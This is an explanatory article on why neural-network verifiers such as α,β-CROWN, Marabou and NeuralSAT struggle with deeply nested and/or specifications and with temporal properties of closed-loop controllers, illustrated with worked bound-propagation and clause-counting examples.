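# Why neural-network verifiers struggle with temporal and deeply nested specifications

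## What a neural-network verifier is asked and how it answers

Neural-network verification is the branch of formal methods (the mathematical proof of properties of software and hardware) that deals with trained networks. A trained network is a function that turns a list of numbers, such as pixel values or sensor readings, into another list, such as class scores or a steering command. Testing evaluates that function at chosen points, while a verifier either proves a statement for every input in a region or finds an input that violates it. Researchers first built verifiers for networks that control autonomous systems and later applied them to image classifiers, where the property to be proved is usually robustness, meaning that a slightly altered picture keeps its label. Since 2020, research groups have entered their verifiers in a yearly competition, VNN-COMP.

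Neural-network verifiers struggle with two kinds of specification. One describes what happens over many steps, when a network steers a machine and then has to react to the result. The other nests many "and"s and "or"s. The difficulty comes from what a verifier accepts as a question and how it computes an answer.

### The query describes the failure

Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, give the standard form of the problem. There is a network f, a condition P on its input and a condition Q on its output, and the claim to prove is

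∀x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x)).

The field's oldest benchmark, ACAS Xu, provides an example of P and Q. Its networks take five measurements that relate an aircraft to an intruder (distance, angles, speeds) and choose one of five advisories. One property the system's engineers wrote is that if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the network does not advise "clear of conflict". Here P specifies an interval for each measurement, and Q is a constraint on the outputs.

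A verifier checks this claim by searching for a counterexample, an input x for which P(x) holds and Q(f(x)) fails. The user has to describe that counterexample in a query. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) states the convention in the competition's rules: the property holds if no input satisfies the query ("unsatisfiable") and fails if some input does. The convention is easy to get wrong because the standard query language, VNN-LIB, leaves the negation to the person who writes the specification, as Cordeiro and colleagues complain. Someone who negates wrongly, or who describes an empty input region, can get "unsatisfiable" back and mistake it for a proof.

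A small network will serve for the rest of this section. It comes from the lecture notes by Bollig (2026), *Verification of Neural Networks*, and has two inputs, one output and three ReLUs. A ReLU is the commonest nonlinear building block of networks: ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The network computes

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂).

The last two terms together always equal x₂, so y is just the larger of x₁ and x₂. Let x₁ range from 1 to 3 and x₂ from 0 to 2, and let the requirement be that the output stays below 3.2. In words, the query is: "Is there an x₁ between 1 and 3 and an x₂ between 0 and 2 for which the output is at least 3.2?" In symbols:

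∃x₁, x₂: 1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 3 ∧ 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 2 ∧ y ≥ 3.2.

Anyone who knows that the network computes a maximum can see that its largest possible output is 3, so the query is unsatisfiable and the requirement holds. A verifier has to work this out from the weights alone.

### Infinitely many inputs, one evaluation of each

The rectangle of inputs in this query contains infinitely many points. The answer covers all of them, but it considers only one run of the network, from input to output, for each point. This is what "single pass" means here. The query has a symbol for the output y but none for the output a moment later, after y has had some effect on the world.

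The restriction extends to the data structure the tools work on. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that came first in both tracks of the 2026 competition, operates on a computation graph. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong et al., 2026) defines this as a finite directed graph without cycles, whose nodes are inputs, constants and elementary operations. In the paper's toy example, ReLU(2x − 1) + 3 becomes a chain of four operations: multiply by 2, subtract 1, apply ReLU, add 3. Because the graph has no cycles, each value depends only on earlier ones, so an algorithm can work through the nodes in order and is sure to finish.

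The definition does not require the graph to be a neural network. It can also contain a vehicle's equations of motion, or a controller joined to a model of the machine it controls, as long as the tool has a rule for each operation. The newest version of the query language, described in *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), also lets one query mention several networks, or several applications of one network. But the number of operations is still finite and fixed before the verifier starts, and the graph cannot represent a value that feeds back into its own computation.

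### Bounds from intervals and from lines

A program can decide a property over infinitely many inputs exactly by going through the network's ReLUs case by case. Each ReLU is either "on" (it passes its input through) or "off" (it outputs zero), and once all their states are fixed, the whole network is a linear function, which is easy to handle. But n undecided ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, which is too many for this to be the first step on most networks. Verifiers therefore start with bound propagation, which computes guaranteed bounds on the output from guaranteed bounds on the inputs.

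The simplest version uses intervals. In the example, x₁ − x₂ lies between 1 − 2 = −1 and 3 − 0 = 3, so ReLU(x₁ − x₂) lies between 0 and 3. ReLU(x₂) lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU(−x₂) is always 0. Adding these bounds gives 0 ≤ y ≤ 5.

The true range is 1 to 3. The upper bound of 5 is correct, but it doesn't settle the query because 3.2 lies below it. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of x₂ as if they could vary independently. Reaching 5 would require x₂ = 0 in the first term and x₂ = 2 in the second. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) ranks interval bounds as the fastest and least precise kind.

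A better method keeps the dependence on the inputs by bounding each ReLU with straight lines. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three cases, all of which occur in the example. If a ReLU's input is never negative, the ReLU changes nothing, so ReLU(x₂) = x₂. If its input is never positive, the output is 0, as with ReLU(−x₂). If its input can have either sign, the ReLU is unstable, as with ReLU(z), where z = x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 3.

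For an unstable ReLU with input between l and u the verifier uses a relaxation, that is, it replaces the curve by two simpler functions that enclose it. The upper one is the line through the end points, u(z − l)/(u − l), which in the example is ¾(z + 1). The lower one is αz, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. Both lines are valid over the whole range, so whatever follows from them is valid too. Substituting the upper line gives

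y ≤ ¾(x₁ − x₂ + 1) + x₂ = ¾x₁ + ¼x₂ + ¾,

and the right-hand side is largest at x₁ = 3, x₂ = 2, where it equals 3.5. The two occurrences of x₂ have now partly cancelled, and the bound has dropped from 5 to 3.5. It is still above 3.2, so the query is still open.

The lower bound depends on the slope α. Suppose the output must also exceed 0.5. Substituting the lower line gives y ≥ α(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ = αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂, which is smallest at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, where it equals α. With α = 0, the bound is only y ≥ 0, which is too weak to decide whether the requirement holds. With α = 1, the bound is y ≥ 1, which is exact and proves the requirement. Every choice of α gives a true bound, so a program can search for a good α without risking correctness. *Fast and Complete* (2020) introduced a fast gradient-based search of this kind into the verification of whole networks, and tuning α is now known as α-CROWN.

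In larger networks the verifier repeats the substitution layer by layer, from the output back to the input. The computation is modest, and Li and colleagues compare it to one backward pass in training. But looseness builds up across layers, which will matter a good deal when many copies of a network are chained together. In *On Optimizing Back-Substitution Methods for Neural Network Verification*, Zelazny, Wu and colleagues (2022) work through a case with only two ReLUs, ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(a − b), where a and b lie between −1 and 1. Intervals give an upper bound of 4 and lines give 3, while the true maximum is 2. The upper line for each ReLU touches its curve at two points, but the sum of the lines, a + 2, is at least 1 above the true sum everywhere. Zelazny and colleagues attribute part of the imprecision of such methods to this effect, and also observe that precision drops sharply as the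 input region grows.

### Splitting until the bounds suffice

When the bounds don't settle a query, the verifier uses branch and bound, which divides the problem into smaller ones and bounds each separately. The most direct way to divide the problem is to pick an unstable ReLU and treat its two states as separate cases.

In the example only one ReLU is unstable. If x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, the ReLU passes its input through and y = (x₁ − x₂) + x₂ = x₁, which is at most 3. If x₁ − x₂ < 0, the ReLU outputs 0 and y = x₂, which is at most 2. Both values are below 3.2, so neither case contains a counterexample and the requirement holds. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) states the general rule that a query is satisfiable exactly when at least one of its sub-problems is. A verifier must therefore rule out counterexamples in every case to prove a requirement, but it can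 stop searching as soon as it finds one.

α,β-CROWN can also cut the input region itself. Smaller regions make for tighter lines, and some ReLUs stop being unstable. It matters where one cuts. A heuristic that Li and colleagues describe takes the linear bound just computed, multiplies the size of each input's coefficient by the width of that input's range, and cuts the input with the largest product. In the bound ¾x₁ + ¼x₂ + ¾ both ranges have width 2, so the products are 1.5 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂. Cutting x₁ in the middle, at 2, gives upper bounds of about 2.67 and 3 for the two halves, and the query is closed. Cutting x₂ at 1 gives 3 and about 3.33, and one half needs further work. With two inputs a bad choice costs an extra step or two. In a large problem the number of sub-problems can grow exponentially with the depth of the splitting, and good choices decide whether the search ends in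 time.

The β in the tool's name belongs to a difficulty with splitting on ReLUs. Go back to the requirement that the output exceed 0.5, and suppose that the verifier had kept α at 0 and split instead. The case x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 is fine, since y = x₁ ≥ 1. In the other case y = x₂, and over the input rectangle x₂ can be as low as 0. In fact it cannot be that low here, because this case assumes x₂ > x₁, and x₁ is at least 1. Bound propagation by itself has no means of using that assumption, and no unstable ReLU is left to split, so the verifier is stuck on a statement that is true. Earlier tools got around this with linear programming, a general optimisation method that is slow for this purpose and hard to run on graphics processors. Wang and colleagues build the assumption into the bound. In this case x₁ − x₂ is negative, so adding β(x₁ − x₂) for any β ≥ 0 can only lower the expression:

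y = x₂ ≥ x₂ + β(x₁ − x₂).

With β = 1 the right-hand side is x₁, and the bound rises from 0 to 1. As with α, every permitted value of β gives a valid bound, and gradient search is used to look for a value that gives a tight one. On a standard set of image-classification problems, Wang and colleagues reported that their method ran up to a thousand times faster than branch and bound with linear programming.

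The complete program first runs the methods that need the least computation. According to Li and colleagues, α,β-CROWN typically begins with an attack, a gradient-guided search for an input that satisfies the query. If the attack finds nothing, the tool propagates bounds once, without splitting. It starts branch and bound only if those bounds are inconclusive, and it keeps searching for counterexamples inside the smaller regions. It reports "verified", "falsified" or, if time runs out, "unknown".

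### Sound and complete

A verifier is sound if every statement it reports as proved is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a definite answer. Bound propagation alone is sound but incomplete. For example, the bound of 3.5 was true but did not settle the question. Branch and bound makes the method complete for ReLU networks because it can keep splitting until no unstable ReLU remains, provided the bounds account for the assumptions made at each split.

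Sampling is the clearest example of an unsound method. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 competition, estimates a network's output range by evaluating the network at many points, and returns "unsatisfiable" if the estimated range contains no violation. The estimate lies inside the true range, so it can miss an input that causes a violation. SobolBox's developer describes such answers as "high-confidence but unsound" in the competition report.

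A complete verifier is guaranteed to answer only if it has enough time, and in practice it sometimes runs out. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, given up to 1,000 seconds per question, failed to answer 2,994 (5%) of 60,000 robustness questions about six image classifiers trained specifically to be verifiable. For one classifier the share was 14%. In the competition's main track the same tool settled 3,164 of 3,373 instances. The organisers' report also includes SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant that runs an attack and then propagates bounds without splitting. SuperSimple found nearly as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN (1,007 against 1,182) but far fewer proofs (544 against 1,982). The gap is partly due to hardware, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor. Still, one would expect this pattern if counterexamples are often easy to find and most of the work goes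 into ruling out every case.

Soundness proofs usually treat numbers as exact reals, but real networks run in floating-point arithmetic and round at every step. When an output is very close to the threshold, rounding can change the answer. The 2026 competition tightened its checking of counterexamples for this reason, though its organisers concede that borderline cases may still depend on the software that runs the network. Anyone can check a counterexample by feeding it to the network, but trusting an "unsatisfiable" answer requires trusting that the verifier is correct. The organisers' goals for later years include proofs that a separate program could check.

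### Two requirements that strain the format

The query about the small network had one inequality on the output and concerned one evaluation. A network that picks a landing spot (y₁, y₂) for a drone might instead be required to choose a spot in one of ten rectangular zones. A spot is in zone k if it satisfies four inequalities, aₖ ≤ y₁ ≤ bₖ and cₖ ≤ y₂ ≤ dₖ, and the requirement joins ten such groups with "or". It still concerns a single evaluation. But the query has to describe a failure, so it negates the requirement, and negation swaps "and" with "or". The landing spot must be outside zone 1 and outside zone 2 and so on up to zone 10, where "outside" means too far left or too far right or too low or too high. That is an "and" of ten "or"s, while the competition's format calls for an "or" of "and"s.

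Suppose a network steers a vehicle that must reach a goal and stay there. The network f turns the current state x (position, speed, heading) into a steering command. The vehicle moves, and its new state is the network's next input. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) formalizes the first half of such a requirement by saying that for every starting state there is a step t, no later than a fixed last step T, at which the state lies in the goal region G. The second half requires the state to lie in G at every step after t. The step t may differ between starting states. No single steering command is right or wrong by this standard, so there is no output of f to which a condition Q could apply. If the vehicle must stay in G forever, there is also no last step T, and no finite graph contains all the evaluations of f that the requirement covers.

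## Nested "and" and "or" in a specification

Suppose the drone's ten landing zones are irregular pentagons instead of rectangles. Each zone then takes five inequalities, and all fifty are different. Each inequality is an atom, meaning that it has no "and" or "or" inside it. The requirement is "all five atoms of zone 1, or all five atoms of zone 2, and so on up to zone 10". This fits in a few lines, but in the form that α,β-CROWN and the competition work with, it has 9,765,625 parts.

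### Why "and" has to be outermost

Logicians use two standard forms for formulas. Conjunctive normal form (CNF) is an "and" of clauses, where each clause is an "or" of atoms. Disjunctive normal form (DNF) is an "or" of cases, where each case is an "and" of atoms. Every formula made of "and", "or" and "not" can be written in either form. The landing requirement is already in DNF and has ten cases, which seems short enough for any program to handle.

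A verifier that proves statements about every input can split an "and" into separate proofs. If A and B must both hold for every input, it can prove A for every input and then prove B for every input. An "or" can't be split this way. Suppose a drone must land in zone 1 or zone 2. If it lands in zone 1 from some starting positions and in zone 2 from the others, the requirement holds, but "always zone 1" and "always zone 2" are both false. The verifier therefore needs a specification with the "and" on the outside.

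A search for a counterexample, by contrast, needs the "or" on the outside, because an input that satisfies "A or B" exists exactly when one exists for A or one exists for B. The two forms are compatible because the query is the negation of the requirement. Negating the requirement's CNF clause by clause gives the query's DNF, with the same number of parts.

The competition states each specification as a query for a counterexample. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes specifications made of disjunctions over conjunctions, for both the input and output conditions. A single query could therefore cover several input boxes. A robustness query was an "or" over all the wrong classes, satisfied if any one of them got the highest score.

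α,β-CROWN's own programming interface uses the requirement side. As Li and colleagues describe it, the tool puts each part of an "and" on its stack of open problems as a separate job. It gathers the parts of an "or" into a vector and computes bounds for all the components together. A region is finished as soon as one component has a positive lower bound. The tool handles any other mixture by first rewriting it in CNF. One of Li and colleagues' examples, if "and" binds more tightly than "or", is

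((F₁ > 0 ∨ F₂ > 0) ∧ F₃ > 0) ∨ F₄ > 0,

and it becomes two clauses, (F₁ > 0 ∨ F₂ > 0 ∨ F₄ > 0) and (F₃ > 0 ∨ F₄ > 0).

Other software does the conversion before the verifier starts. In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2022) presented a compiler that turns readable specifications into queries. They assumed verifiers that accept only inequalities joined by "and", so their compiler negates the requirement, converts it to DNF and writes a separate query for each case. In their example, a network of over 20,000 nodes steers a car against a cross-wind. If f(x, y) is the network's output, f(x, y) + 2x − y had to stay between −1.25 and 1.25. The value can fail by being too low or too high, so the compiler writes two queries. The verifier Marabou took about 20 seconds to rule out both failures.

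### Counting the clauses

The conversion to CNF applies the distributive law over and over. For two groups of two atoms,

(a ∧ b) ∨ (c ∧ d) = (a ∨ c) ∧ (a ∨ d) ∧ (b ∨ c) ∧ (b ∨ d),

with one clause for every way of picking one atom from each group. Let c(F) be the number of clauses that a formula F produces. An atom is a single clause, so c(atom) = 1. Joining two formulas with "and" puts their clauses side by side, so c(F ∧ G) = c(F) + c(G). Joining them with "or" pairs every clause of one with every clause of the other, so c(F ∨ G) = c(F) · c(G).

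A zone with m inequalities therefore gives m clauses, and joining n such zones with "or" gives mⁿ clauses. For example, ten zones with five inequalities each make a formula with fifty atoms, which expands to 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 clauses of ten atoms each.

The same two rules show which shapes are cheap.

| Requirement | Clauses | Atoms in each clause |
|---|---|---|
| "and" of n atoms | n | 1 |
| "or" of n atoms | 1 | n |
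| if p atoms all hold, then q atoms all hold | q | p + 1 |
| "or" of n groups, each an "and" of m atoms | mⁿ | n |
| "and" of n groups, each an "or" of m atoms | n | m |

Robustness belongs in the top row because the right class must beat each of the others. An "or" of two or more groups stays manageable as long as at most one group contains more than one atom, because multiplying by a group size of 1 doesn't change the total. An "or" over many groups that each contain an "and" is hard to handle, and temporal requirements such as "at some step, and at every step after it" easily produce one.

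A cleverer conversion can't shorten the CNF for the ten zones by dropping clauses if the atoms can be true or false independently. If the ten atoms in any one clause are false and the other forty are true, every zone has a false atom, so the requirement fails. Every other clause still holds, because it contains a different atom for at least one zone, and that atom is true. Without the chosen clause, the formula would therefore be true when it should be false.

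All fifty atoms concern the same two numbers, y₁ and y₂, so they are not independent. Fifty straight lines divide a plane into at most 1 + 50 + 1,225 = 1,276 pieces, and the requirement is either true throughout a piece or false throughout it. A program that used this geometry could describe all the outputs that violate the requirement with at most 1,276 polygons. This advantage disappears when a network has many outputs. With ten outputs and the same fifty atoms, the limit is above ten billion pieces.

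The wording of a specification can matter as much as the geometry. Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes may label a picture only "husky" or "malamute". We could write this as "husky beats all 999 other classes, or malamute beats all 999 other classes", which becomes 999² = 998,001 clauses in CNF. We could also require, for each of the 998 forbidden classes, that husky or malamute beats it. This version is equivalent except when there are exact ties, and it is already in CNF, with 998 clauses of two atoms. Mechanically converting the first version would not produce the second.

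Bounds can also shorten the formula before any conversion. If one pass of bound propagation shows that three of the five inequalities in every zone hold over the whole input region, only two per zone remain, and the count drops to 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

### Regions that are not boxes

One cheap shape in the table, the implication, does a job that has little to do with logic. "If A, then B" means the same as "not A, or B". Li and colleagues give the example of a condition g(x) ≤ 0 that must hold only where the state x lies within distance 1 of the origin. As an "or" this is

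‖x‖ > 1 ∨ g(x) ≤ 0,

and α,β-CROWN checks it as a vector with the components ‖x‖ − 1 and −g(x).

The rewriting is useful because the tool accepts only boxes as input regions, with one interval for each input, and a disc is not a box. The user draws a box around the disc and verifies the "or" over the whole box. Points outside the disc satisfy the left half of the "or" and need no further proof. The only extra requirement is that the computation graph also output ‖x‖ − 1.

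Proofs that a controller is stable depend on nested "and" and "or". They usually concern a region where some function V of the state, roughly an energy, is below a threshold ρ, and such regions can have almost any shape. Within the region, V must fall by a fixed fraction at each step and the next state must stay inside the surrounding box. Li and colleagues write this as "V(x) ≥ ρ, or both conditions hold". With d state variables, staying in the box takes 2d inequalities, so the CNF has 2d + 1 clauses of two atoms, which is small even for large d. Li and colleagues warn against the simpler requirement that V fall everywhere in the box, because that proof is likely to fail even when the controller is stable in the region that matters. A benchmark in the 2025 competition used rings, c₁ < V(x) < c₂, which add one atom to each clause.

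### What one "or" costs on a region

A formula can be short in CNF and still be hard for the vector check. Take one input x between −1 and 1 and the requirement that F₁ > 0 or F₂ > 0, where

F₁ = x + 0.1 and F₂ = 0.1 − x.

F₁ is positive to the right of −0.1, and F₂ is positive to the left of 0.1. At every point, at least one of them is positive, so the requirement holds. But both functions have a minimum of −0.9 on the interval, F₁ at the left end and F₂ at the right end. Neither component has a positive lower bound, so the check fails.

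The check fails because it requires a single disjunct (one part of the "or") to hold on the whole region, and here none does. Tighter bounds would not help, because the functions are straight lines and their bounds are already exact without relaxation. There is also no ReLU to split on. Cutting the input interval at 0 completes the proof, since F₂ is at least 0.1 on the left half and F₁ is at least 0.1 on the right half. Any cut between −0.1 and 0.1 would also work, because both functions are positive there.

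With more inputs, the place where one disjunct takes over from the other is a line or a surface, and the verifier has to split boxes all along it. Let s be the sum of the inputs, each between −1 and 1, and let F₁ = s + 0.1 and F₂ = 0.1 − s. A verifier that halves undecided boxes along each input in turn finishes with 2 boxes for one input, 62 for two inputs and 1,916 for three. Boxes far from the surface s = 0 are settled early. A box that touches it is settled only when s varies so little across the box that one of the functions stays positive, so the small boxes collect along the surface. If they need side length h, their number grows roughly like (1/h)ᵈ⁻¹ for d inputs. Making the overlap ten times narrower makes h ten times smaller, so the verifier needs about ten times as many boxes with two inputs and a hundred times as many with three.

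The number of cuts needed also depends on the direction of the surface. If only x₁ decided which function is positive, a single cut across x₁ would be enough for any number of inputs. But an image has thousands of inputs, and cutting boxes to follow a slanted surface through that many dimensions is infeasible. Ordinary robustness avoids this problem because each of its clauses has only one atom, but the husky-or-malamute requirement has it even though its CNF is short.

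Some of this work comes from checking the disjuncts one at a time. In the example, the average of F₁ and F₂ is 0.1 at every point, so at least one of them is always positive. This proves the requirement without any cuts, for any number of inputs. A linear-programming solver finds such averages automatically. Given the query "F₁ ≤ 0 and F₂ ≤ 0", it reports that the two inequalities contradict each other.

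Weighted averages don't always suffice when a network's slope changes. Suppose that, to the right of 0, F₂ falls eleven times as steeply as before. The requirement still holds on the interval from −1 to 1, but no weighted average of F₁ and F₂ is positive throughout, because the weight on F₁ would have to be below 0.55 at x = −1 and above 0.9 at x = 1.

α,β-CROWN has acquired a partial remedy of another kind. Li and colleagues mention an extension called Clip-and-Verify, which uses linear constraints that the tool used to discard to trim the input region. Applied to the example, the idea works as follows. A counterexample must satisfy F₁ ≤ 0, so it must lie to the left of −0.1, and on that part F₂ is at least 0.2. This argument also survives the bend, since the bend lies in the part that has been trimmed away. With a slanted surface it achieves less if the trimmed region has to be a box again: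 for two inputs, F₁ ≤ 0 only lowers the upper limit of each input from 1 to 0.9. In the 2025 competition report the tool's developers state that Clip-and-Verify can cut problem size and running time by over half when verifying functions like V. Requirements of that type do contain "or"s, but the figure covers the whole method, including its tighter bounds inside the network.

The vector check also makes the ten-zone expansion look wasteful. Suppose the tool has computed which of the fifty atoms certainly hold throughout some region. It can prove a clause there if at least one of the clause's ten atoms is among them. It can prove all 9,765,625 clauses exactly when some zone has all five of its atoms among them, because otherwise one could pick an unproved atom from every zone, and those ten would form an unproved clause. So on any single region the tool could test the original formula with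 fifty bounds and skip the conversion, which is the idea behind encoding formulas with minimum and maximum. The advantage of the expansion is that the tool can divide the input region differently for each clause. A clause needs only one atom to hold on each box, while testing the original formula directly requires the whole box to land in one zone.

### Naming the parts

The Tseitin encoding, an old technique from logic, limits the growth of normal forms by naming each sub-formula with a new true-or-false variable. For the landing problem, let zₖ stand for "the spot is in zone k". Six clauses define zₖ. Five state that zₖ implies each of the zone's five atoms, and the sixth states that the atoms together imply zₖ. The requirement is then the clause z₁ ∨ z₂ ∨ … ∨ z₁₀, which brings the total to 61 clauses. The query instead needs ten clauses, each stating that one zₖ is false, for a total of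 70. An eleventh zone adds six clauses to the requirement or seven to the query, whereas the plain conversion multiplies the total by five.

However, the new formula has variables that the network doesn't compute. Whether z₁ is true depends on the input, so a solver has to choose its value while searching for that input. A tool that proves each clause separately for all inputs can't handle "not z₁, or the first atom of zone 1", because z₁ is not a node in its graph and has no bounds. The encoding is for solvers that search for the input and the truth values together.

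Such solvers also normally take queries in CNF. The landing query, an "and" of ten "or"s, is already a CNF with ten clauses, so a logic solver would not need the names here. The names become necessary when the layers of "and" and "or" alternate once or twice more.

Verifiers already search the network itself in this way. Each ReLU is an "or" of its two states, so a network with n ReLUs is an "and" of n "or"s, and its DNF has 2ⁿ cases. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, identify these disjunctions as the source of the combinatorial blow-up in the field. Branch and bound avoids listing all the cases, whereas normal-form conversion expands the specification before the search has produced any bounds. Splitting the specification step by step would let the verifier skip cases in the same way. If the input region rules out a violation of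 the first side of zone 1, the verifier can discard all 5⁹ = 1,953,125 cases that contain this violation at once.

### Marabou and NeuralSAT

Marabou comes close to this. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a solver that searches for values that satisfy every constraint in a given set. Some constraints are linear, and others are piecewise linear, which means that they become linear once one has chosen a case. ReLU and maximum are piecewise linear, and so is an "or" of linear inequalities. One can also write the "or" as a maximum, since at least one of five margins is positive exactly when the largest is. The landing query then needs ten maximum constraints instead of millions of cases.

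Wu and colleagues show how the solver prepares such a constraint. For y = max(x₁, x₂), it adds two variables for the gaps, a₁ = y − x₁ and a₂ = y − x₂, and requires both to be at least 0. At least one of a₁ ≤ 0 and a₂ ≤ 0 must also hold. To try either case, the solver only has to change the upper bound of one variable, so its linear-programming engine can continue with its existing equations instead of rebuilding its tables. In Wu and colleagues' measurements, this reduced the engine's running time by more than half. Between splits, the solver tries to reduce the total violation of all piecewise-linear constraints to zero, and it splits next on the constraint with the most influence on that total. If the violation reaches zero, the solver has found a counterexample.

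The engine also considers the atoms of a case together. When Marabou proves "unsatisfiable", its proof contains, for each final case, a weighted combination of the linear constraints that contradicts the variable bounds. The sum of the two straight lines F₁ and F₂ is such a combination, so a solver of this type needs no cut there.

On 745 problems from four applications, Marabou 2.0 was at least twice as fast as an early version on 428 and at least ten times as fast on 263. Its median peak memory fell from 604 to 57 megabytes. These results compare two versions of the entire program and don't report specifications with many "or"s separately. Marabou also ran without graphics processors in 2024, which puts it at a disadvantage against α,β-CROWN on large networks, where bounding tens of thousands of regions at once helps greatly.

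Marabou lacked clause learning at that time, though its developers were adding it. Clause learning is the main reason modern logic solvers can handle very large formulas. When a series of choices leads to a contradiction, the solver identifies which choices were responsible and adds a clause that forbids that combination from then on. In the landing problem, it might find that a spot cannot violate side 1 of zone 1 and side 3 of zone 2 at the same time. One learned clause with two literals would then remove 5⁸ = 390,625 cases, wherever they would have come up in the search.

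NeuralSAT, Duong and colleagues' tool, applies clause learning to neural-network verification. It uses DPLL(T), a scheme that couples a search over true/false variables with a separate arithmetic solver. The search sets a variable and infers the values that existing clauses force on other variables. The arithmetic solver then uses linear programming and bound propagation to test whether any input is still consistent with these values, and it may fix further variables. After a contradiction, NeuralSAT learns a clause and returns to an earlier choice. It also restarts occasionally with a different order of choices, keeping the learned clauses.

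Duong and colleagues demonstrate this on a network with two ReLUs whose output must not exceed 0. The initial upper bound on the output is 1, which is inconclusive. The solver then makes its only guess, that the second ReLU is off. This lowers the bound to −1, so any counterexample must have the second ReLU on. With that fact, the bounds show that the first ReLU must be on too. Linear programming then finds that no input satisfying the remaining constraints gives an output above 0, which completes the proof.

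On a set of hard problems, NeuralSAT verified 53% more with clause learning and restarts than without them. It also clearly outperformed Marabou in the same evaluation. By the 2025 competition, NeuralSAT ran on graphics processors, and it finished second, behind α,β-CROWN. A verifier can therefore combine a search over truth values with fast parallel computation of bounds.

NeuralSAT's true/false variables, however, stand for the states of neurons. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024), which adapts parts of NeuralSAT for another tool, describes them the same way. The arithmetic part of the solver tests each partial choice of states against the specification. The clauses the solver learns are about which ReLUs can be on or off together, and the 53% measures how much those clauses help. Giving the specification's atoms their own true/false variables would be a natural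 extension of DPLL(T), which logic solvers apply to formulas of any shape. Neither the 53% nor Marabou's speed-ups indicate how much this would help with a requirement like the ten zones.

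## Properties over time and what can be decided about them

Requirements about time naturally produce the same kind of formula as the artificial example of the ten landing zones. For instance, "the vehicle reaches the goal and stays there for five steps" is an "or" over the possible arrival steps, with an "and" over five steps for each one.

### Traces and temporal operators

A network and the machine it steers, each feeding its output to the other, form a closed loop. Control engineers call the machine the plant. If f is the network and P the plant, the loop computes

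xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ, f(xₖ)),

and the sequence of states x₀, x₁, x₂, … is a trace. Each state makes some atoms true and others false, for instance "the distance to the obstacle is at least 2 metres". A temporal formula is a condition on which atoms hold at which steps.

The standard notation is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. It adds four operators to the usual "and", "or" and "not". Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, survey its use in robotics and define the operators in this way:

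| Operator | When it holds at step t | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ○φ ("next") | φ holds at step t + 1 | the brake is on at the next step |
| □φ ("always") | φ holds at step t and at every later step | the car never leaves its lane |
| ◇φ ("eventually") | φ holds at step t or at some later step | the robot reaches its charger |
| φ U ψ ("until") | ψ holds at some step t′ ≥ t, and φ holds at every step from t to t′ − 1 | the gate stays closed until the train has passed |

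A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 0. The operators can be nested, and their order matters. In the survey's example a robot patrols an office building, and its task is

□◇O₁ ∧ □◇O₂ ∧ □(busy ⇒ ¬C) ∧ ◇B.

The first two parts require the robot to keep returning to both offices forever. The third requires it to stay out of the conference room C during meetings, and the last requires it to visit the break room B at least once. Swapping the operators gives ◇□O₁, which means that the robot eventually enters the first office and never leaves. The vehicle that must reach a region G and stay there has a requirement of this form, ◇□G.

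Signal temporal logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic proposed in 2004, is closer to what a verifier can use. Its atoms are inequalities on real numbers, μ(x) ≥ c, and its operators carry time windows. □[a,b] φ means that φ holds throughout the window from a to b, counted from the present moment, and ◇[a,b] φ means that φ holds at some point in that window. Bollig gives the typical requirement that whenever a variable reaches a critical threshold γ, it soon falls back below γ. If "soon" means within five steps, the formula is □(x ≥ γ ⇒ ◇[0,5] x < γ). STL also defines a robustness value, which measures by how much a trace satisfies or violates a formula.

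Maler and Nickovic defined STL for continuous time, but a loop that runs in steps has states only at those steps. A formula about those states doesn't cover what happens in between. If a drone moves three metres per step, it can pass through a wall one metre thick without violating "the drone is not inside the wall".

A safety property is one whose violation can always be detected after finitely many steps. For example, a car that has left its lane has violated the requirement to stay in it, whatever the car does later. A liveness property can't be violated in finitely many steps, because every finite trace has some continuation that satisfies it. A robot that hasn't visited the break room after a million steps may still go there next. Adding a time window turns "eventually" into a safety property, since ◇[0,9] p has permanently failed if p is false at all ten steps. A finite trace can neither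 prove nor refute ◇□G, because a vehicle inside G may leave again and a vehicle outside may come back.

A counterexample to a safety property is a starting state and a number of steps, which fits into a finite computation graph, whereas a counterexample to a liveness property is an infinite trace.

### Correct decisions and an incorrect trace

One way to try to avoid all this is to verify each decision on its own, as the ACAS Xu properties do. Suppose an aircraft is flying towards a balloon ten steps directly ahead. At each step the controller advises left or right, which shifts the aircraft sideways by one unit. To pass safely, it must be at least three units to one side when it draws level with the balloon. A sensible requirement on a single decision is "while the balloon is ahead and less than three units off the course, don't advise flying straight on".

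A controller could advise right when the aircraft is on its original line and left when it is to the right of that line. It never advises flying straight on, so a verifier can prove the requirement for every input. But the aircraft alternates between right and left, and after ten steps it is back on its original line and hits the balloon.

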